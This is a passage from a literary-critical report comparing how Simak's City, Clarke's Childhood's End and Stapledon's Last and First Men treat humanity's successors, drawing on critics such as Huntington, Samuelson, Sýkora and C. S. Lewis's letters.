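As servants, the Overlords have more in common with Jenkins. Like him, they outlive the people in their care and manage them by controlling what they know. Karellen hides first his appearance and then his purpose, while Jenkins hides the recipe for poisoning the ants. Unlike the Overlords, Jenkins doesn't want what his charges have. He wants Websters to look after, and when there are none he transfers his loyalty to the Dogs, apparently because a Webster once asked him to. No Overmind gives him orders. He could have shared the recipe, and it is hard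 to imagine Karellen having comparable freedom. Jenkins has only a house, though, while the Overlords have a home and a people to return to.

### What the successors keep

The Dogs may owe their refusal to kill to humans, although critics, including Ewald, usually contrast it with human violence. Jenkins served the family of Tyler Webster, who would not commit murder even to save his species. Jenkins seems to teach the Dogs something very like the conscience of the later Websters, without the history that made it necessary. The Dogs preserve these ethics faithfully but forget that humans held them first.

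The Great Brains reconstruct the history of all the earlier human species, including episodes that the Third Men had lost, but this knowledge makes them no kinder to the humans in their cages. Their makers had taken intellect to be the essence of humanity, so they passed it on and discarded the rest, including affection and bodily pleasure, as leftovers from the animals.

Clarke's children keep neither human ethics nor human learning. McGuirk notes in *Science Fiction’s Renegade Becomings* (2008) that the Overmind wants only the children, "the less verbal and socialized the better", which would explain why the baby Jennifer overtook her brother. On this account, whatever a child has learned from its parents is a hindrance. Of all the successors in the three books, the children descend most directly from humans, yet they have the least use for anything humans made. Human culture goes instead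 to the Overlords, who have a recording of Jan's voice and a whale for their museum.

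## Do the books and their critics treat the change as a gain or a loss?

Reference works tend to put the three books in different categories. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Evolution* groups *City* with stories in which humanity hands the Earth on to inheritors, usually machines but sometimes animals, and finds "a curious inverted nostalgia" in many of them. It places *Childhood's End* beside two works by Theodore Sturgeon, among stories that fit human evolution into a universal scheme. It calls *Last and First Men* an odd mixture of optimism and pessimism and, in a passage about species that degenerate, "curiously un-Darwinian". Natural selection doesn't make one species higher or lower than another, but Stapledon's narrator constantly ranks his species, and humans repeatedly rise again from the beasts.

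The exodus in *City* can be read as a gain if one follows the people who leave rather than the dogs who stay. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction takes this view in its entry on Simak, which describes humans escaping the "Arrested Development" of the human body to "find Transcendence on Jupiter". Its entry on evolution, however, lists *City* as a book about a species whose time is over.

Direct comparisons between the books are mostly brief. Glenn (2016), in *Golden Age Sci-Fi 75 (13)*, calls *City* a "Stapleton-Like epic", misspelling Stapledon's name, presumably for its long view of history. He says it covers only "a millennium or so", but the tales cover more than ten thousand years. A personal blog, Perrynomasia (2011), likens *City* to *Childhood's End* because in both humanity evolves past caring about the Earth. The comparison only partly holds, because Simak's people change by machine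 and can change back. Locus' *Yesterday's Tomorrows* pairs Clarke with Stapledon and suggests that both may have left their characters thin on purpose, because all humans look much the same against so vast a universe.

Canavan compares *City* with novels by H. G. Wells and Kurt Vonnegut, not with Stapledon's or Clarke's. Alexei and Cory Panshin discuss both Stapledon and Simak in *The World Beyond the Hill*, their long history of science fiction, but it stops in 1945, according to Yee's (2010) review of the same title. There seems to be no sustained study of all three novels. This report therefore draws some of the closest parallels, such as the one between the Great Brains and the Overlords, from the novels themselves and not from any critic.

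### Misanthropy and paradise in *City*

The science fiction writer Robert Silverberg knew Simak and thought him a thoroughly kind man. But his *Introduction to Clifford Simak's City*, written for a 1995 edition, calls the book "basically an excursion into misanthropy". The Websters make a series of decisions, many of them disastrous, until nothing remains of human history or culture on Earth. Silverberg also quotes Simak, who said many years later that the series was partly wish fulfilment. Simak wanted a world with the gentleness, kindness and courage that he missed in the real one, so he turned his animals and machines into "the kind of people I would like to live with". He said they had to be dogs or robots "because people were not that kind of folks".

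That is hard to read as praise of humanity. But the virtues Simak lists are those people have always admired in each other, and he still calls the dogs "people". He seems disappointed in humans for failing to meet a human standard. Canavan likewise finds a "submerged" humanism beneath the surface anti-humanism of *City*, and Sýkora thinks the Dogs carry on ideals that humans held but never reached. Simak's mood can fairly be called misanthropic, but he was probably not a thorough misanthrope, since he sent most of the human race to paradise.

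Many translators and publishers abroad dropped the title *City*, so they had to decide what the book is about. Sýkora lists the French *Demain les chiens* ("Tomorrow the Dogs") and the German *Als es noch Menschen gab* ("When There Were Still People"). The French title refers to humanity's heirs, and the German one to the people who are gone. Sýkora would have called the book *Desertion*, after the story he considers central. That would be the harshest of these titles, since desertion is a soldier's crime and Simak wrote the story in wartime.

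Sýkora nevertheless takes the attractions of Jupiter seriously. He compares Fowler's first minutes as a Loper with *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, a 2008 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being whose powers of health, thought or feeling far exceed what any human can now attain, and he argues that such a life could be extremely worthwhile. He imagines someone who finds joy in every day, hears music as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad Muzak, and speaks a descendant of English that can express thoughts no ordinary human could have. Fowler, too, finds that he has a sharper mind and a more beautiful world around him than anyone on Earth has dreamed of.

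Yet Sýkora discusses the exodus under the heading "Humans' hedonistic suicide". He draws on the biochemist Ladislav Kováč, who predicts that humans will die out because they always want more pleasure and always get used to what they have. Eventually, he expects, they will put their energy into enjoyment rather than into having children. Kováč thinks most people would happily live in a virtual world, whereas the philosopher Robert Nozick had argued that we would refuse to plug ourselves into a machine that could give us any experience we liked.

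If life as a Loper is anything like the life Bostrom describes, choosing it is not suicide, because the people who become Lopers go on living. The human species ends, but a species does not make decisions, so it cannot choose suicide. Kováč's prediction is a much better fit for Geneva, where the last city-dwellers occupy themselves with hobbies until they get bored and go to sleep. The Lopers run about on a real planet and discover things about it, without being plugged into anything.

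Still, we have only the Lopers' word for how good their life is, and they judge it with Loper minds. If the converter made any creature delighted with Jupiter, however poor its life there, the people in the dome would see the same thing, men going out and not coming back. Bostrom's posthuman is a somewhat better judge than Fowler, who is happy within minutes, before he has done anything, because the posthuman still listens to music and has had a long time to compare his new life with his old one.

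A sceptic could check one thing in Simak's story, because the engineers in the dome could test the improved metal that Fowler suddenly knows how to make. If it worked, that would be evidence that Lopers think better than humans, though not that they live better. Mark R. Kelly, reviewing the book for Black Gate, doubts Fowler's idea that human brains are naturally slow and foggy, and sees no reason to think the human mind is poorly suited to its environment. He may be right, but that wouldn't show that the human mind is well suited to Jupiter.

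The opponents of the exodus have the same problem in reverse. Tyler Webster, who has never been a Loper, mourns the ideals and dreams of mankind with a human mind. No judge in the story is neutral, since even Fowler, once he is human again, relies on his memory of being a Loper.

### Did Campbell object to the ending of humanity?

Sýkora conjectures that Campbell resisted "Desertion" and the ants story because of their view of humanity, and Campbell's general outlook lends this some support. Yee quotes the Panshins' list of the principles Campbell expected of his writers, which ends with "human dominion over the universe". Silverberg reports that other writers had similar suspicions about the ants story, since Campbell would never have liked the idea of passively handing the planet over to insects. But Silverberg also wonders whether Campbell just found the story an inconclusive way to finish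 the series.

Simak took at face value Campbell's stated reason for refusing the ants story, that the series had run long enough. "I never argue with an editor," he said. That reason doesn't apply to the first refusal of "Desertion", which David Wixon, Simak's friend and literary executor, considers a mystery. Wixon, who has read Simak's journals, speculates that Simak or Campbell already had a series in mind and held the story back for it.

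Campbell was willing to imagine the end of humanity. In his own story "The Last Evolution" (1932), the machines, not their makers, finally become pure consciousness. As editor he published Lester del Rey's "The Faithful" in 1938, in which animals inherit the Earth, and "Though Dreamers Die" in February 1944, in which machines do. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction mentions all three in its survey. Such endings didn't put Campbell's readers off either. They voted "Aesop", in which Jenkins removes the last free humans from the Earth, the best story in its issue, ahead of an instalment of a long-awaited E. E. Smith serial. Simak's explanation for the ants story should be accepted unless a letter from Campbell turns up that disproves it.

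### Exhilaration and sacrifice in *Childhood's End*

Critics have disagreed about whether *Childhood's End* unites the children's ascent and the death of their world in one story. Huntington thinks it does. He finds a two-stage myth of progress in Clarke's fiction, in which people first advance through reason and technology, and then a higher power lifts them into a state where technology no longer matters. He compares this to St Paul's lines about becoming a man and putting away childish things.

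In Clarke's other novels, according to Huntington, the two stages come apart. The spacecraft in *2001* become trivial once the hero has been transformed, and the hero of *The City and the Stars* turns away from transcendence to make the Earth's deserts fertile again. In *Childhood's End*, the Overlords connect the stages. Huntington expresses their position as an equation:

Humans / Overlords = Overlords / Overmind

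In Childhood's End, the Overlords are as far above humans as the Overmind is above the Overlords. Yet human children join the Overmind, which makes the lowest of the three equal to the highest. Huntington admits that this is illogical but thinks it makes artistic sense. The novel can express both the thrill of progress and the loss it brings, because the Overmind "conserves the human spirit as it destroys it". Jan Rodricks, who has the curiosity and courage of the old humanity, lets the reader measure the sacrifice.

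A year earlier, Samuelson had called the book "an impressive failure". He complains of its banal style, its puppet-like characters and its habit of explaining one impossibility by another. He also dislikes the choice it seems to offer between staying separate individuals like the Overlords, who understand things only from outside, and giving up "the responsibilities of maturity" to dissolve into something like God. The characters take some pride that humanity was chosen, which helps to offset their fear of extinction. Samuelson sees religious orthodoxy in this readiness to call the inevitable good. He thinks the book doesn't live up to its title and gets no further than "a median stage of adolescence".

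Huntington replies that there is no such choice, because in Clarke's scheme only a species that has held on to reason can go beyond it. He concedes that the style is banal and that the Overmind is frustrating, since we know it only by its consequences. This concession weakens his case more than he admits. Clarke shows the loss in detail, down to the toys the children leave behind, but readers have to take the gain on trust. The children lose their personalities before they leave the Earth, so it is unclear what part of the human spirit the Overmind could be conserving. The equation shows that the children have risen, but not that anything of them has survived. Huntington could answer that transcendence is incomprehensible by definition, but then the novel cannot show that it was worth the loss. The novel can still move readers, and even Samuelson finds "melancholic majesty" in the closing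 pages.

Clarke's notice that the opinions in the book are not his own is little help, because he doesn't specify which opinions. Samuelson calls it cryptic and suspects that Clarke knew science fiction readers might reject a choice between devilish science and mystical union. A simpler explanation is that Clarke meant Karellen's decree that the stars are not for Man, which a lifelong campaigner for space travel could hardly have endorsed. From the Heart of Europe's *The Americans who married C.S. Lewis and Arthur C. Clarke* reprints his account of meeting the Christian writer C. S. Lewis in an Oxford pub and refusing to abandon "our diabolical schemes of interplanetary conquest". If the notice was about space travel, it has no bearing on whether Clarke thought the children's fate a good one.

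### Stapledon's closing speech

The Last Men have nothing to be transformed into, so the youngest of them, who speaks at the end of *Last and First Men*, has to find value in a humanity that will end. He begins with a concession, which Christianity Today's *Olaf Stapledon, Neglected Titan* quotes: "Great are the stars, and man is of no account to them." He says that a star gave birth to humanity and a star is killing it. But the stars are blind, he says, and humans have actually achieved something, however small. He calls humanity "a brave theme that makes music also of its vast accompaniment", meaning the storms and stars around it.

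A piece of music does not become pointless when it ends. The ending is part of its shape, and the speaker wants his people to make a good one. He therefore says that it is very good "to have been man", without claiming that humanity will live on in some other form. The Last Men can enter the minds of the dead because, in Stapledon's universe, past minds are eternally present to anyone able to perceive them. So when the speaker calls humanity a beauty in "the eternal form of things", he means literally that the past still exists and that no disaster can remove it. "Man" here covers all eighteen species, including the ones that later species replaced.

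One might suspect the speaker of saying whatever will comfort the dying, especially as the narrator has just despaired of finding any beauty in extinction. The Panshins, in Yee's summary, accuse Stapledon of "too much affection for the tragic" and contrast him with the pulp writers E. E. Smith and Edmond Hamilton. The criticism fits the Last Men, who are strangely ready to admire their own doom. But the speaker claims that a good thing does not become worthless by ending, not that the catastrophe is good. One can believe this while wishing the good thing had lasted longer.

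In Christianity Today, William Holt compares Stapledon to Nietzsche, whose prose Christians may enjoy even if his philosophy makes them uneasy. Holt sees in the novels an attempt to find consolation "in a universe where God has not spoken".

### C. S. Lewis on Stapledon and Clarke

A Pilgrim in Narnia's *C.S. Lewis’ 1st SciFi Fan Letters* (2019) reproduces a letter of December 1938 in which Lewis explains that the "desperately immoral outlook" of *Last and First Men* and of an essay by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane made him write his first space novel, *Out of the Silent Planet*. He gave that outlook to his villain, a physicist named Weston. In a later letter to Clarke, which appears in A Pilgrim in Narnia's *A Sarcasta-Review of the Ransom Trilogy by J.B.S. Haldane* (2015), he complained that Stapledon's *Star Maker*, which he misnamed "Star Gazer", ended in "sheer devil worship".

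Lewis read *Childhood's End* in December 1953 and was overwhelmed. In a letter to Joy Davidman, the American writer he later married, he ranked the novel above anything by Stapledon and said that the children's departure had brought tears to his eyes. He wrote that Clarke was a modern author who understood that some things may have "a higher claim than the survival or happiness of humanity". A Pilgrim in Narnia's *Love Seeds Over Literature* (2015) prints the letter in full.

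Lewis judged Stapledon and Clarke differently, although both do away with our species, because he objected to what he called scientism. In notes that A Pilgrim in Narnia quotes, he defines it as the belief that the supreme moral end is to perpetuate our own species, even if we must strip it of pity, happiness and freedom to do so. For example, when Stapledon's Fifth Men need Venus, they exterminate the intelligent creatures that live in its ocean. In Clarke's novel, by contrast, the survival of the species gives way to something greater. This reminded Lewis of Christ's demand that his followers hate father and mother, and of the Trojans in Virgil's *Aeneid*, some of whom sail on to Italy while others stay behind in Sicily.

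The principle is consistent, but Lewis did not apply it very fairly. The Last Men hardly worship survival, since they have to force themselves to work for it, and the closing speech values humanity without requiring it to continue. Clarke's children lose their pity and freedom, two of the things Lewis accused scientism of taking away. They lose them for the sake of something higher, but Karellen's only theory about the Overmind is that it is trying to grow, which sounds rather like Weston's ambition on a larger scale. The comparison with the Trojans would suit *City* better, because the people there decide for themselves whether to go.

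Another Christian novelist, John C. Wright, detests the ending that Lewis admired. In SciFiWright's *C.S. Lewis, H.G. Wells and Arthur C. Clarke*, he calls the book barely disguised Gnosticism, the ancient belief that the material world is a prison from which a few enlightened souls escape. He objects that Gnostics give up on the unenlightened, whereas Christian salvation is open to anyone. The objection fits the parents in Clarke's novel, who cannot follow their children. Wright also believes that Clarke wrote the novel to rebut Lewis, but his evidence consists of parallels between the books, and Lewis's letter shows no sign that he noticed a rebuttal.

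Lewis thought the Overlords should have been completely resigned to their fate, without any hint of jealousy or future revolt, like the great pagans in Dante's Limbo who live in desire but without hope. He also found Clarke's ideas about the higher state neither very new nor very profound, and wished Clarke had philosophised less and left it a mystery. This preference for mystery may help explain why he loved *Childhood's End* but hated *Star Maker*, in which Stapledon describes at length a creator who makes universes as experiments. Clarke keeps the Overmind almost entirely out of sight, which left Lewis free to imagine something better.
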